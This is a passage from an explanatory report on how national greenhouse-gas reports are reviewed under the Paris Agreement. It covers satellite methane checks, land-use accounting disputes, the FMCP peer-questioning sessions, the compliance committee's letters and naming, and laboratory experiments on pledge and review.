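These powers applied only to countries with binding targets under the protocol. South Africa, as a developing country, had no target, so no Kyoto team could have adjusted its fertiliser figures. Under the Paris rules, its inventory gets the same kind of review as Germany's, but the reviewers have less power than Kyoto teams had.

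### Which problems reviewers find most often

The addenda on the EU and Germany contain 58 findings, and the South African addendum contains another 28 on the inventory. The table sorts all 86 by their main problem, but only approximately, because many findings involve more than one problem.

| Main problem | EU | Germany | South Africa (inventory) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing item | 11 | 14 | 7 | 32 |
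| Unclear method or explanation | 16 | 11 | 13 | 40 |
| Wrong, doubtful or inconsistent entry | 1 | 5 | 8 | 14 |
| Missed target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Missing items and unclear methods account for 72 of the 86 findings, or 84%. When an entry was wrong, reviewers usually noticed because it disagreed with another part of the same submission. The comparison with the International Fertilizer Association is one of the few times they used an outside source to question a figure. A mistake repeated throughout a country's tables and text would have been much harder to catch.

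Reviewers found no missed targets partly because the emissions data in these reports end in 2022, before any of the target years. South Africa's first target year is 2025. Its next BTR, due at the end of 2026, does not have to include 2025 emissions, so the result may not appear until the report due in 2028.

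## What have climate reviews missed?

Expert reviewers have little evidence of an error when a wrong number is the same throughout a country's report and comes from a method that the rules allow. A small example is methane from gas stoves, which a country can estimate with a default factor from the IPCC guidelines. If it documents the calculation, reviewers have no obvious reason to object. But researchers who measured gas stoves in Latin America found 6 to 19 times as much methane as the default factors imply, according to the International Energy Agency's yearly survey, *Global Methane Tracker 2026* (2026).

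To find an error like this, reviewers would have to check the report against data that did not come from the country's own calculations. They occasionally do, as with South Africa's fertiliser figures. Scientists can also measure greenhouse gases in the air, but the reporting rules don't require countries to do so. AI developers' test results would also need a second source, but there is no equivalent to air measurements for AI.

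### The Washington Post investigation

In November 2021, during the Glasgow climate conference, The Washington Post (2021) compared the emissions that 196 countries had reported to the UN with independent scientific estimates. Only 45 countries had submitted figures for 2019, so the reporters used a statistical model to estimate what the others would have reported (Common Dreams, 2021).

The highest independent estimate was 57.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, while countries' latest reports added up to 41.3 billion. The Post treated only part of the difference as underreporting, because many reports were out of date, some UN data were wrong, and no country takes responsibility for international flights and shipping. After allowing for these problems, it put the gap at between 8.5 billion tonnes, which is more than the United States emits in a year, and 13.3 billion.

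At least 59% of the gap came from how countries account for land, mainly the carbon they say their forests absorb. Methane accounted for another 1.6 to 2.1 billion tonnes, and fluorinated gases for a smaller amount.

According to one entry in the UN's data, land in the Central African Republic absorbed 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2010, enough to cancel out Russia's annual emissions. The figure was doubtful even without satellite data to check it against. After the Washington Post pointed it out, the UN climate secretariat said it would ask the country about it.

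The secretariat blamed the overall gap on differences in the format, scope and timing of reports. This was partly right, since developing countries then reported under looser rules and some 45 countries had submitted no new emissions figures since 2009. The Paris rules should help with these differences, but they do much less about inaccurate figures that are complete and up to date.

### Methane seen from space

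A team led by James East at Harvard has since compared reported methane with satellite observations for 161 countries. The Salata Institute's *Worldwide Inference of National Methane Emissions by Inversion of Satellite Observations* (2025) summarises the method, which works backwards from the methane in the air to the places that released it:

1. The team spread each country's reported emissions over a map with squares as small as 25 kilometres across.
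2. A computer model of winds and atmospheric chemistry calculated how much methane a satellite should detect if those emissions were right.
3. The team compared the result with what the satellite instrument TROPOMI had measured in 2023.
4. They adjusted the emissions in each square to fit the measurements better, while giving some weight to the reported figures.
5. They divided the adjusted emissions among sources such as livestock and gas wells, and added them up by country.

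Human activity released an estimated 375 million tonnes of methane in 2023, 15% more than the 326 million that countries reported to the UN. The plausible range was 299 to 392 million, so the reported total could still be right. Part of the gap may exist because the estimate includes 24 million tonnes from hydroelectric reservoirs, which countries generally leave out of their reports.

The differences are much larger for individual countries. The satellite estimate was more than 50% above the reported figure in 44 of them, and at least 23% below it in another quarter. The table gives four examples in millions of tonnes of methane. Some of its figures are calculated from differences given by the Salata Institute.

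| Country and source | Latest UN report | Satellite estimate for 2023 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, oil and gas | 8.5 | 13.2 | 55% higher |
| India, waste | 2.8 | 6.1 | 117% higher |
| China, coal | 21.2 | 14.0 | 34% lower |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo, waste | 5.9 | 1.9 | 68% lower |

China seems to have overreported its methane emissions from coal by 7 million tonnes, which a government trying to hide its emissions would be unlikely to do. The discrepancy probably arose because Chinese mining has shifted towards surface mines, which release less methane, and the official estimate has not been adjusted for this. An earlier study, *Observed changes in China's methane emissions linked to policy drivers* (2022), estimated China's total methane emissions at 50 million tonnes a year, close to the official figure of 54 million.

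Satellite estimates can be wrong too. East's team put methane from rice in Bangladesh at seven times the reported figure, but the rice grows among natural wetlands that also release methane, and the two sources are hard to distinguish from space. The team had too few satellite observations over Indonesia to correct the country's methane figures for coal. The method starts from what a country reported, so where observations are sparse, the estimate stays close to the official figure, and the match is no evidence that the official figure is right.

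Russia's reported methane emissions from oil and gas are still in dispute. The Post found that they fell millions of tonnes short of independent estimates. East's team found the reported figure about right, but with a large margin of error.

The evidence is stronger for oil and gas as a whole, where East's global estimate was 32% above the reported total. Before its operators lost contact with it in 2025, another satellite, MethaneSAT, observed 45 regions that account for half the world's onshore production. According to Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution*, the emissions MethaneSAT detected far exceeded those in official inventories. In the ten countries where the satellite covered more than a quarter of production, its results closely match the IEA's estimates of emissions per unit of fuel, although the IEA also draws on satellite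 data.

Much of the undercounting probably comes from methods the rules permit. An emission factor is an average, but leaks vary widely in size. In one study the IEA cites, researchers detected no methane at more than half of the oil and gas sites they visited, while the top 10% of emitting sources produced about 90% of the emissions. If the measurements behind a country's emission factor missed the few worst leaks, its estimate will be far too low even if the arithmetic is correct.

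Reviewers can see that a country has used a default emission factor for a major source and recommend a more detailed method, but they can't tell from the documents that a particular valve has been leaking for months.

Reviewers also can't check figures that a country has not sent. New Energy World reports an estimate by Ember, an energy think tank, that 89% of the methane from coal mines in 2023 went unreported to the UN because countries report so infrequently. This gap comes from late reporting, which is easier to fix than bad measurement.

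### Fluorinated gases and countries that sample the air

Fluorinated gases leak from refrigerators, air conditioners and electrical equipment. The Post found that dozens of countries did not report them at all. Reviewers can easily spot this kind of gap, but it isn't always a breach, since the Paris flexibility rules let some developing countries leave these gases out.

Vietnam did report fluorinated gases, but its figure for 2016 was 99.8% below the one in a leading scientific database. Officials told the Post that the country's more recent reports assumed the gases did not escape from cooling equipment. That assumption was wrong, since American supermarkets lose an average of 25% of their refrigerant every year. A reviewer who knew about refrigeration could have challenged it without measurements if the report stated it.

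The database figure for Vietnam is itself a calculation. Air samples are a more independent check, and they suit fluorinated gases particularly well because people make all of them. If air picks up a refrigerant as it crosses a country, equipment or a factory there almost certainly released it. With methane, scientists have to subtract what comes from wetlands.

The United Kingdom and Switzerland use such measurements to check their own inventories. The UK measures the air from tall masts around the country and compares it with the cleaner air arriving from the Atlantic, measured at a station on Ireland's west coast. The Met Office, the national weather service, uses a model of the winds to work out what emissions would explain the difference. Switzerland relies partly on a research station at the Jungfraujoch, high in the Alps. Both governments publish the comparisons alongside their inventories.

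In Britain, atmospheric measurements suggested that the national inventory was overstating emissions of HFC-134a, a refrigerant used in car air conditioning. This led its compilers to recheck their assumptions about how much leaks out. The measurements did not replace the official figure and could not have shown which assumption was wrong. Compilers still need their own records of equipment and refills to find the mistake.

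Few countries have a network like Britain's, but satellites observe almost all of them. East's team has made its software for methane free and open so governments, researchers and campaigners can run the comparison every year. East told the Salata Institute the software was user-friendly even for people without a doctorate in the field. If so, reviewers could use it as well, although the reporting rules don't call for it.

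### Land use

The land gap is the largest of the three, and it is mostly a disagreement about definitions. It is at least 5 billion tonnes a year by the Post's figures, and the IPCC's 2022 assessment put the difference between the two ways of counting at about 5.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Countries generally count all the carbon that their managed land absorbs, and they may define managed land broadly. Global models count only what people caused directly, for example by planting trees or letting a cleared forest grow back. Trees also grow faster because there is more carbon dioxide in the air. Countries usually include that extra growth in their inventories when it happens in managed forests, while the models treat it as natural.

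Suppose a country's managed forests absorb 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, 30 million because of replanting and 70 million because of the changing atmosphere. The country reports all 100 million, while a global model counts only the 30 million from replanting. Both figures are correct descriptions of the same forest, and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air is the same whichever is used.

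A review team would find no error here, because the country has followed the IPCC guidelines and will state this in its report. The definition still matters a great deal for climate policy, because a government can subtract the larger figure from its fossil fuel emissions. The Post found that China, Russia and the United States could each subtract more than half a billion tonnes a year. Many scientists think countries should claim only the absorption that results from clear action they have taken. If scientists use one definition to calculate how far the world must cut emissions, and countries use the other to measure their progress, countries could reach "net zero" on paper too early.

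CIFOR-ICRAF's *IPCC Expert Meeting on Reconciling anthropogenic land use GHG estimates* (2025) records a meeting the IPCC held in Italy on reconciling land-use greenhouse gas estimates. The simplest remedy is to convert one set of figures into the other's terms before comparing them, which doesn't require either side to admit a mistake.

#### Malaysia's forests

Some of the land gap comes from doubtful data, and Malaysia is the best-known case. It reported that its forests absorbed more than 243 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2016, which cut its reported emissions by 73%. Indonesia claimed about as much absorption for a forest more than five times the size. Several scientists told the Post that Malaysia's figure would make sense only if all its forests were growing about as fast as young saplings.

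UN reviewers had already called the figure "unusually large" and failed to reproduce it with any of three methods. But they could only query it, and it remained in Malaysia's accounts. When the Post asked about the figure, a Malaysian official defended it by saying that UN experts had reviewed the country's information intensely for seven months.

Other problems in the same report were harder to find by reading it. Malaysia reported converting no land to cropland in 2016, but satellite data for that year show a net gain of about 410,000 acres of oil palm plantations. The country also used an outdated emission factor to estimate emissions from farmland on drained peat at 29 million tonnes. A peat specialist who redid the calculation for the Post got 111 million. A well-read reviewer might have questioned the emission factor, but the missing plantations would have been very hard to spot without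 maps or satellite images.

In a submission to the global stocktake, Climate Policy Lab (2023) argued that countries apply the IPCC guidelines inconsistently, particularly to carbon sinks such as forests. Lack of capacity is probably part of the reason. In their first biennial transparency reports, countries reported needing help with land use more often than with any other area, according to *Boosting transparency of forest data*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

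### A high score for accuracy

The first biennial transparency reports did well when outside researchers assessed them on paper. Pingault and Martius (2025), in *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC*, looked at the reports that 105 parties had submitted by 27 February 2025, or 78 if the EU and its members count as one. They scored the reports on two dimensions:

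- data, which includes the quality of the inputs, the methods, the treatment of uncertainty and the completeness of the inventory;
- governance, which includes what a report says about the institutions and other groups involved.

The companion brief, *Are countries delivering on transparency?*, from the international forestry research organisation CIFOR-ICRAF, found that data reporting was generally accurate but information on governance was limited. It recommends detailed checklists or standard questionnaires for governance, and better input data and more advanced estimation methods for the inventories.

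Pingault and Martius assessed how countries reported their data. A country can score well on accuracy by using a recognised method, stating its margin of error and reporting data for every year, none of which establishes how much methane its gas wells leaked. Accuracy could therefore score well even though satellites disagree widely with many national figures.

The sample probably also makes the results look better than they are. Ninety reports were still missing, all from countries outside the UN's list of industrialised nations, and richer countries were much more likely to have submitted early. The countries that had not yet reported may well be those with the weakest data.

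## What happens after the expert review?

After the experts publish their findings, other governments question the country in a stage called the facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress (FMCP). The country answers written questions, then makes a statement and takes more questions in an open session. Separately, a compliance committee follows up with countries that don't submit an NDC or a biennial transparency report (BTR), or don't take part in the FMCP. The Hiroshima framework for AI developers has no public questioning.

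### How countries question one another

The FMCP takes place at the twice-yearly meetings of the Subsidiary Body for Implementation, a standing UN body open to every country in the climate talks. Questions must concern how the country is carrying out and achieving its NDC, or its efforts on climate finance. The table shows the main steps, with dates for the third session, in Bonn. The dates come from UNFCCC's *Third working group session of the Facilitative, Multilateral Consideration of Progress (FMCP3)* and the session's official record.

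| Step | Rule | Third session (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Any country may send written questions | Between three and two months before the session | 8 March to 8 April |
| The country makes its "best efforts" to answer in writing | One month before, or two weeks for developing countries that need longer | 8 May or 25 May |
| The country makes a statement and takes questions | At the session | 10, 12 and 13 June |
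| The secretariat publishes a record | Within a month | 2 July |

*Message to Parties to the Paris Agreement* (Gardiner, 2026), a letter from the body's chair to governments, sets out the format for the fourth session, which is the same as for the third. Each country records a video presentation in advance and gives a live statement of no more than five minutes. Countries speak in groups of four or five and then take questions together, with about 90 minutes for each group. If five countries use all their speaking time, about 13 minutes remain for each country's questions and answers. The first session, in June 2025, allowed more time, with two hours for three countries, according to UNFCCC's *Reflection session on FMCP led by SBI chair* (2025).

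Campaigners and researchers can attend as observers, and anyone can watch online, but only governments may ask questions. A country can reply that a written question is outside the scope of the process. Gardiner advises governments to submit detailed technical questions in writing and ask policy questions in person.

Governments can ask about some things that the expert reviewers may not consider. The imaginary country in the earlier examples forecast that it would miss its 2030 target by 14 million tonnes. Reviewers may not use that forecast, but another government could publicly ask which policies will close the gap. A question about whether the target is ambitious enough would be harder to justify, because the scope covers achieving the NDC, not how demanding it is. Nobody rules on whether the answer to either question is adequate.

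### The third session

Thirty-seven countries, including China, Brazil, Germany, Indonesia and the United Kingdom, presented in Bonn in June 2026. Together they produce half of global emissions, according to C2ES's *Turning Global Climate Commitments into Implementation*.

The official record, UNFCCC's *Procedural summary report on the facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress* (2026), counts 182 written questions, an average of about five per country. Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom asked all of them. Five of these seven also presented at the session, so the countries they questioned could question them in return. Bhutan, Latvia, Lithuania and Uruguay received no written questions.

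More governments asked questions in person than in writing. In person, 24 governments asked 148 questions. They included Belize, the Cook Islands, Gambia, Malawi and Samoa, none of which had sent anything in writing. Written questions probably favour governments with enough staff to read dozens of long reports in English and spot what is missing. Responding to a five-minute statement takes less preparation.

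About half the questions asked in the room were about NDCs and policies to cut emissions, according to UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026). Around a fifth were about the institutions and laws countries had set up for reporting. The rest covered subjects such as climate finance, technology transfer and carbon markets.

Time ran out before countries could answer 42 of the 148 questions, or 28%. The organisers invited the 22 countries concerned to reply in writing. The UNFCCC page for the session now lists follow-up responses from 21 countries, so most of the missing answers seem to have arrived. But posting a written answer weeks later puts less pressure on a government than replying in front of other delegations.

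The format also encourages countries to talk about their successes. Gardiner describes the FMCP as an opportunity to "understand and commend" progress, and asks countries to highlight their achievements as well as their challenges. Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, told the session that his country had doubled the share of renewable energy in its grids in six years and was installing 1,200 household batteries a day. Ministers will naturally pick figures like these, so questioners have to raise whatever is left out.

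Delegates could also join informal dialogues, with 14 rounds of five-minute conversations. C2ES reports that negotiators liked an earlier trial of these dialogues because they could compare working methods.

### The queue

The first three sessions covered three, nine and 37 countries, for a total of 49 by July 2026. The secretariat scheduled another 37 for the fourth session, at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye, in November. That would leave 108 of the treaty's 194 members still waiting, according to the compliance committee's July report, UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026).

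Questioning on the second BTRs is supposed to begin at the end of 2027. Only one regular session, in mid-2027, falls between Antalya and the new round. To finish the first round in time, that session would have to cover nearly three times as many countries as the largest session so far. If each session keeps to 37 countries, the first round will last until mid-2028 and overlap with the second.

Longer sessions alone would not clear the queue, because the questioning has more or less caught up with the expert reviews. Countries take their turn roughly in the order in which they submit their reports and complete their reviews. The first four sessions together would cover 86 countries, and experts had conducted only 84 reviews by July 2026. Further reviews depend on scarce money and experts.

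Two rules may help. The least developed countries and small island states can take part as a group. A country that has not submitted a BTR within a year of the deadline, which for the first BTRs meant by the end of 2025, must take part anyway at the next available opportunity. C2ES notes that in that case other countries could base their questions on other documents, such as the country's older climate reports.

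Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal* reports that the summit ended on 22 November without an overarching political agreement, after governments failed to settle their differences over fossil fuels and finance. The FMCP has the advantage of not requiring countries to agree on a text, since each country answers only for itself.

### Complaints about the FMCP, and the case for it

The most obvious complaint is that the questions come too late. Many first BTRs contain emissions data only up to 2022, so a country presenting in June 2026 was answering questions about figures more than three years old, with its next report due six months later.

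The process can also be repetitive. Experts have already checked the report for technical problems, and C2ES complains that governments have mostly used the FMCP for technical exchanges too. It wants them to use the open session for contentious subjects: who is responsible for climate finance, whether the conditions attached to NDCs have been met, and where a country's policies fall short of its target. Some of the countries that presented at COP30, the November 2025 conference in Brazil, said nobody had asked them anything demanding, even though they had invited difficult questions.

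One reason may be that every government will get its own turn. A delegate who embarrasses another country in June can expect the same treatment in November, and may want that country's vote or money in the meantime.

Hardly anyone outside the climate talks follows the sessions either. C2ES says people routinely treat transparency as a niche technical exercise. Before the June session, it urged the countries running the COP conferences to send ministers or other senior figures instead of technical negotiators. Australia sent its minister, and Brazil sent the president of COP30, André Corrêa do Lago. He told the session that without transparency there was no credible way to assess whether countries were meeting their commitments.

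C2ES makes a similar case for the FMCP as the place where countries "go on record" about whether they are keeping their own promises. The global stocktake covers only collective progress, and an expert review ends in a technical document that few people read. In the FMCP, a named official has to speak for the government on camera, and other governments can respond.

I'd put more weight on the record than on the pressure.

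The recordings and written answers stay online, so a researcher can check in 2028 whether a country did what its minister said in 2026. But a government faces no penalty for giving an evasive answer.

### What the compliance committee can do

The compliance committee has 12 members, two from each of the UN's five regions, one from the small island states and one from the least developed countries. C2ES lists four situations in which it can take up an issue:

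1. A country asks for help itself.
2. A country has not submitted its NDC, its BTR or, where required, its advance information on climate finance, or has not taken part in the FMCP.
3. A country's reports show "significant and persistent inconsistencies" with the reporting rules.
4. Many countries face the same problem, which the committee calls a systemic issue.

The Paris Agreement's compliance committee can pursue a country for failing to announce a new target, but not for missing one it has announced. It also cannot impose penalties, as its counterpart under the Kyoto Protocol could.

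In practice the committee writes letters, sends reminders and holds consultations, which take place online because it can't afford to hold them in person. It discusses individual cases in private. It has also prepared a guide to the help available for countries struggling with their NDCs or BTRs. In July 2026 its members were still working out how to use the formal measures open to them.

The committee can even have trouble deciding which countries must submit a document. Developed countries must send advance information on climate finance every two years, but the treaty's members have no agreed list of developed countries. According to the UNFCCC, some committee members would go by how a country describes itself in its BTR, while others would use a list attached to the 1992 climate convention.

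### Do the committee's letters work?

Countries had until 10 February 2025 to submit new NDCs with targets for 2035. Only 13 of the 195 members at the time met the deadline, according to Carbon Brief's *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges* (2025). Many countries had also missed the deadline for the first BTRs, six weeks earlier. The committee opened 208 cases that year, and submissions then rose considerably. The table combines counts from the committee's reports and UN announcements. The March figures are calculated from the July ones.

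| Date | Countries with a new NDC | Countries that had met their mandatory reporting requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2025 | 65 | 92 |
| 27 March 2026 | 139 | 104 |
| 10 July 2026 | 149 of 194 | 105 of 119 |

The 119 countries do not include the least developed countries and small island states, which report at their own discretion. Twenty-eight of these states had also submitted a BTR by July. By late October, 137 countries had submitted one, covering about 85% of global emissions, according to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026).

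The UN's own account, UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026), says that by March the committee could "see firsthand the results of its work". That may be right, but the timing doesn't prove it. The committee wrote to every country with outstanding obligations, so there is no similar group of late countries without letters to compare them with. Governments were also under other pressure to submit. The UN published a summary of the new NDCs before the COP30 conference in November 2025, and 64 of the 65 NDCs submitted by 2 October arrived in time for the summary, according to UNFCCC's *A pivotal year for the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement compliance mechanisms*.

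The committee has no grounds to open a case against a least developed country or small island state for not submitting a biennial transparency report (BTR), which allows a rough comparison with countries that must submit one. Between October 2025 and March 2026, 13 of the roughly 28 countries with an overdue mandatory report submitted it (46%), compared with nine of about 58 countries with discretion (16%). This fits the idea that a duty backed by letters increases reporting. But the countries with discretion are also poorer and have fewer staff to write reports, which could explain the gap even if the committee had no effect.

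Whatever its cause, the surge had nearly stopped by the summer. Between late March and 10 July, only one more country met its mandatory reporting requirements, and ten sent new NDCs. India was one of the ten, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *45 länder saknar fortfarande nya klimatplaner* (2026), a report in the Swedish trade press. Egypt, Vietnam, Argentina and the Philippines, all among the world's 40 largest emitters, had still not sent theirs. Some countries had obvious reasons for the delay, such as Sudan, where civil war had halted preparations.

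Some governments replied to the committee with a date for submitting their NDC or BTR and then missed that date too. In July the committee decided to write to them individually.

### Naming the countries that don't reply

Twelve countries with a missing NDC or BTR had not answered any of the committee's letters by July 2026. In March the committee had put off deciding whether to name them, and its members still disagreed in July. The committee invited the 12 countries to a consultation in September and agreed to consider naming them in the annual report, depending on their responses.

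At its September meeting, the committee decided to go ahead and name the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and North Korea in its annual report, according to UA.News' *Paris Agreement Committee names three countries without NDCs*, relaying a report by Climate Home News. By then they were the only countries that had neither submitted the missing documents nor replied. The committee said it had named them to encourage engagement, and it invited them to a meeting in early 2027. It also acknowledged that limited capacity and national circumstances may explain delays.

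Nine of the 12 had replied or submitted something within about two months of the July meeting. The prospect of being named may have prompted them, but so may the invitation to talk that they had just received, or the approach of another climate conference.

The three named countries are a poor guide to who matters most for the climate. Egypt, Vietnam and Argentina also lacked new NDCs, according to UA.News, but the committee named only the three that had stayed silent. A government can apparently avoid being named by replying to the committee. Anyone can already look up missing NDCs in the public registry, so what naming adds is an official rebuke.

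### Reports that break the rules

The committee can take up a missing document without the country's permission. If a country has submitted a report, the committee's rules let it consider "significant and persistent inconsistencies" between that report and the reporting rules only "with the consent of the Party concerned". Even then, the result is a facilitative discussion.

The committee has not yet decided what counts as significant or persistent. By July 2026 it had considered 43 final expert review reports and seen a demonstration of the secretariat's internal database of the problems recorded in them. It had also discussed possible criteria with the lead reviewers. Some members volunteered to keep working on the criteria before the September meeting.

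"Persistent" is hard to apply while most countries have submitted only one BTR. If the word means that a country repeats a fault after reviewers have pointed it out, the committee will have to wait for reviews of the second reports.

Deciding what counts as "significant" is a separate problem. The committee must base its consideration on the reviewers' recommendations and the country's comments on them, but the recommendations don't reflect how many tonnes of emissions are at stake. If the committee only counted recommendations, it would include South Africa's ostriches and leave out the unexplained gap in the country's fuel figures.

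The consent rule probably matters more than either definition, because a government that has something to hide can refuse consent. A government with an honest technical problem may welcome the attention, especially if it leads to funding or training.

### When a country leaves

None of these procedures applies to a country that leaves the treaty. On the day he took office in January 2025, President Trump signed an order to withdraw the United States, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, as LatestLY's *Paris Agreement 10 Years On* records. The United States, the world's second-largest emitter, no longer has to send the BTR due at the end of 2026 or answer other countries' questions, and the compliance committee can't open a case against it.

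The United States had submitted an NDC with a 2035 target shortly before Trump's inauguration. In July 2026 the compliance committee complained that the public registry still labelled as "active" some NDCs from countries that were not members of the treaty, including countries that had left. The committee didn't name the countries, but only the United States has left.

The withdrawal also lowered the UN's estimate of the pledges' combined effect. In October 2026 the UN calculated that they would cut global emissions by 6% by 2035, down from the 10% it had estimated a year earlier, according to Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). Part of the drop came from removing the American pledge. But the earlier estimate also used modelled figures for many countries that had not yet submitted NDCs, so the four-point difference does not measure the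 effect of the withdrawal alone.

The compliance figures show even less of what the treaty has lost. In July the committee found that all 194 members had an NDC in force, but this counts older NDCs for the 45 countries without a new one. The withdrawal of the United States doesn't affect the result because the committee counts only current members.

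## Does reporting and review change what countries do?

A treaty can make governments send reports without changing anything else they do. Supporters of the enhanced transparency framework say it also gives countries better data about themselves, builds trust between them and leads them to cut emissions further. The evidence that it improves data is fairly good, but the evidence that it builds trust is thin, and the evidence on emissions is mixed.

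### Better data at home

The practitioners who met in Bangkok in 2025 described gains beyond the new working groups and databases, and one comment from the meeting was that "the process is richer than the result". According to GIZ, several countries projected their emissions for the first time, and many developing countries reported more recent figures than before. Some had replaced a rushed, one-off effort with a procedure they could use again.

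The Commonwealth Secretariat gives two reasons why this might happen. Ministries have to pool their data to complete a biennial transparency report, which reveals gaps between plans and practice. Countries also have a financial motive, because bodies such as the Green Climate Fund want evidence of national systems and reliable data before they approve large investments.

Most of this evidence is testimony from people who prepared the reports. Only two of the 56 Commonwealth countries answered the secretariat's survey. Mauritius finished its report in five months thanks to good planning, while poor coordination between institutions delayed Grenada. The link between reporting and finance is also uncertain, since a government with capable staff will probably write both better reports and better funding applications.

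The reports themselves are firmer evidence that reporting rules change what countries do. The Paris rules require more of developing countries than the old ones did, so when many of these countries publish a full inventory document for the first time, the new requirement is the most likely reason.

It's less clear that the gains will last. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, gave Commonwealth countries about $14.9 million to prepare BTRs, but the money often arrived late. Participants in Bangkok wanted grants that cover several reports. A government that gets money for one report at a time may lose its inventory staff before the next.

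### Trust between countries

Article 13 establishes the framework "to build mutual trust and confidence". Trust matters because a government that expects others to break their promises has less reason to keep its own. Trust between governments is hard to measure, and the closest evidence comes from a laboratory.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, had 195 German university students play a game in groups of five. Each player had five cheap chips worth 10 cents and 15 expensive chips worth €1, and could keep them or contribute them to the group. The game had three steps:

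1. Players proposed a target for the group's total contribution, and the median proposal became the target.
2. Each player pledged a number of chips.
3. Players contributed in two stages, and saw what the others had given in the first before deciding on the second.

Each contributed chip earned every player 5 cents. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every player lost €20. Each chip above 50 cut the risk of that loss by two percentage points. Contributing an expensive chip above that threshold therefore cost a player €1 and returned an average of 45 cents to that player (40 from the lower risk and 5 from the ordinary return) and €2.25 to the group as a whole. The group did best if everyone contributed all their chips, but each player was better off keeping the expensive ones.

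Some groups played only this game. In others, players also graded one another from 1 ("very good") to 6 ("insufficient"), and everyone saw the average grades. The grading took place after the pledges, between the two contributions or at the end, depending on the version. The grades did not affect earnings.

To measure trust, Barrett and Dannenberg asked players to guess how much the others would give and paid €1 for a good guess. Players who expected one more chip from the others gave about three-quarters of a chip more themselves. The grading raised these expectations only indirectly. It led groups to set higher targets, which led to higher pledges, and players who saw high pledges expected more.

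Information could also destroy trust. In the six least successful groups, an average of 1.66 players gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, and the other players saw this and gave less in the second. The 11 most successful groups had one such player in total. Accurate reports that a large emitter is doing very little could have the same effect on other governments.

Even in the groups without grades, players saw everyone's pledges and contributions. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding peer judgement to complete transparency, and it can't show what would happen if countries stopped reporting.

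In another, more encouraging laboratory game, which tested the economist Harstad's bargaining model of pledge and review, the procedure made groups more efficient. This may be because players who cooperate only when others do could find out without risk whether their partners were willing to cooperate.

### Higher pledges, but little more action

In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, grading clearly affected what players said they would do. They proposed an average target of about 79 chips without grading, and about 92 when they knew that grades would come after either the pledges or the final contributions. Pledges also rose, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

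Contributions changed less. The largest increase was 19%, in the groups that graded at the end, and it reduced the average risk of the €20 loss from 84% to 62%. If grading had no effect, a difference that large would still occur by chance about one time in nine. Players in these groups received their grades after their last decision, so any effect must have come from knowing the grades were coming.

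That is weak evidence of an effect, but it isn't good evidence that there was none. Each version had only nine or ten groups, and the groups that graded at the end gave anything from 25 to 95 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg want governments to combine review with other measures, such as agreements on particular gases or industries.

*Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) reports bleaker results from a later experiment with 371 people recruited through the National University of Singapore. In groups of three, they chose how much to produce in each of 18 rounds. Players who produced more earned more, but they also raised everyone's risk of a disaster that would wipe out a player's earnings for the round.

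After three ordinary rounds, some groups made pledges every three rounds, with or without fines for breaking them. In some groups, players also ranked one another, and the player with the best reputation had a tree planted in their name.

| Version | Pledges below the player's usual production | Choices that kept to the pledge | Average production |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledges or ranking | | | 23.5 |
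| Ranking only | | | 23.2 |
| Pledges | 33.1% | 90% | 23.6 |
| Pledges and ranking | 16.3% | 94% | 23.5 |
| Pledges and fines | 18.7% | 98% | 24.0 |
| Pledges, fines and ranking | 13.1% | 96% | 23.6 |

The best level for the group was 19.2 units each, and no version of the game came close to it. Players nearly always kept their pledges, but most had not pledged to produce less than they already did. Those who produced more got worse rankings and did not cut back afterwards.

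Grading raised pledges in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, while ranking seems to have made them less ambitious in Del Ponte and colleagues' experiment in Singapore, although the Singapore result is no longer statistically significant after they correct for the number of comparisons. Repetition may explain the difference. The German students in Barrett and Dannenberg's game played for money only once, so they never had to make a new pledge after breaking an old one. The players in Singapore pledged up to five times and saw after each round who had kept their word. Countries also pledge and report repeatedly, so they are more like the players in Singapore.

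Neither game had voters, newspapers or ministries, through which pressure on a real government would have to work.

### How voters react to foreign criticism

In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz tested whether criticism from abroad affects public opinion. In their main experiment, in 2018, 2,884 American adults read about a future in which the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and promised to cut emissions by 25%. Each participant was randomly assigned to read that the government had passed no new laws, cut emissions by 5% or cut them by the full 25%. A random half also read that many countries said the US should be ashamed of itself.

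| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as promised | 73% | 70% |

Criticism had a large effect only when the government had partly kept its promise. Most people already disapproved of a government that had done nothing, and few changed their minds about one that had done what it said.

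Foreign criticism increases the approval a government gains by keeping its word. Without criticism, approval is nine points higher for the full 25% cut than for a 5% cut. If other countries criticise the government only when it falls short, the difference is about 30 points. Criticism of the 5% cut lowered approval by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans.

Three further experiments tested possible limits. In one, the government apologised and promised to do more, which reduced the damage from 22 points to 8. In another, it told foreigners not to meddle, which helped much less. The last, with 2,878 people in January 2021, found no clear difference between criticism from allies and from other countries.

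Tingley and Tomz randomly chose which participants read the criticism, so the experiment is good evidence that criticism caused the drop in approval. But they made sure that participants heard about it, whereas very few Americans would have heard a question asked at the Bonn session in June 2026. The scenario was also hypothetical, and participants judged a policy, not a politician they might vote for. The results may not apply to other countries, especially those without elections.

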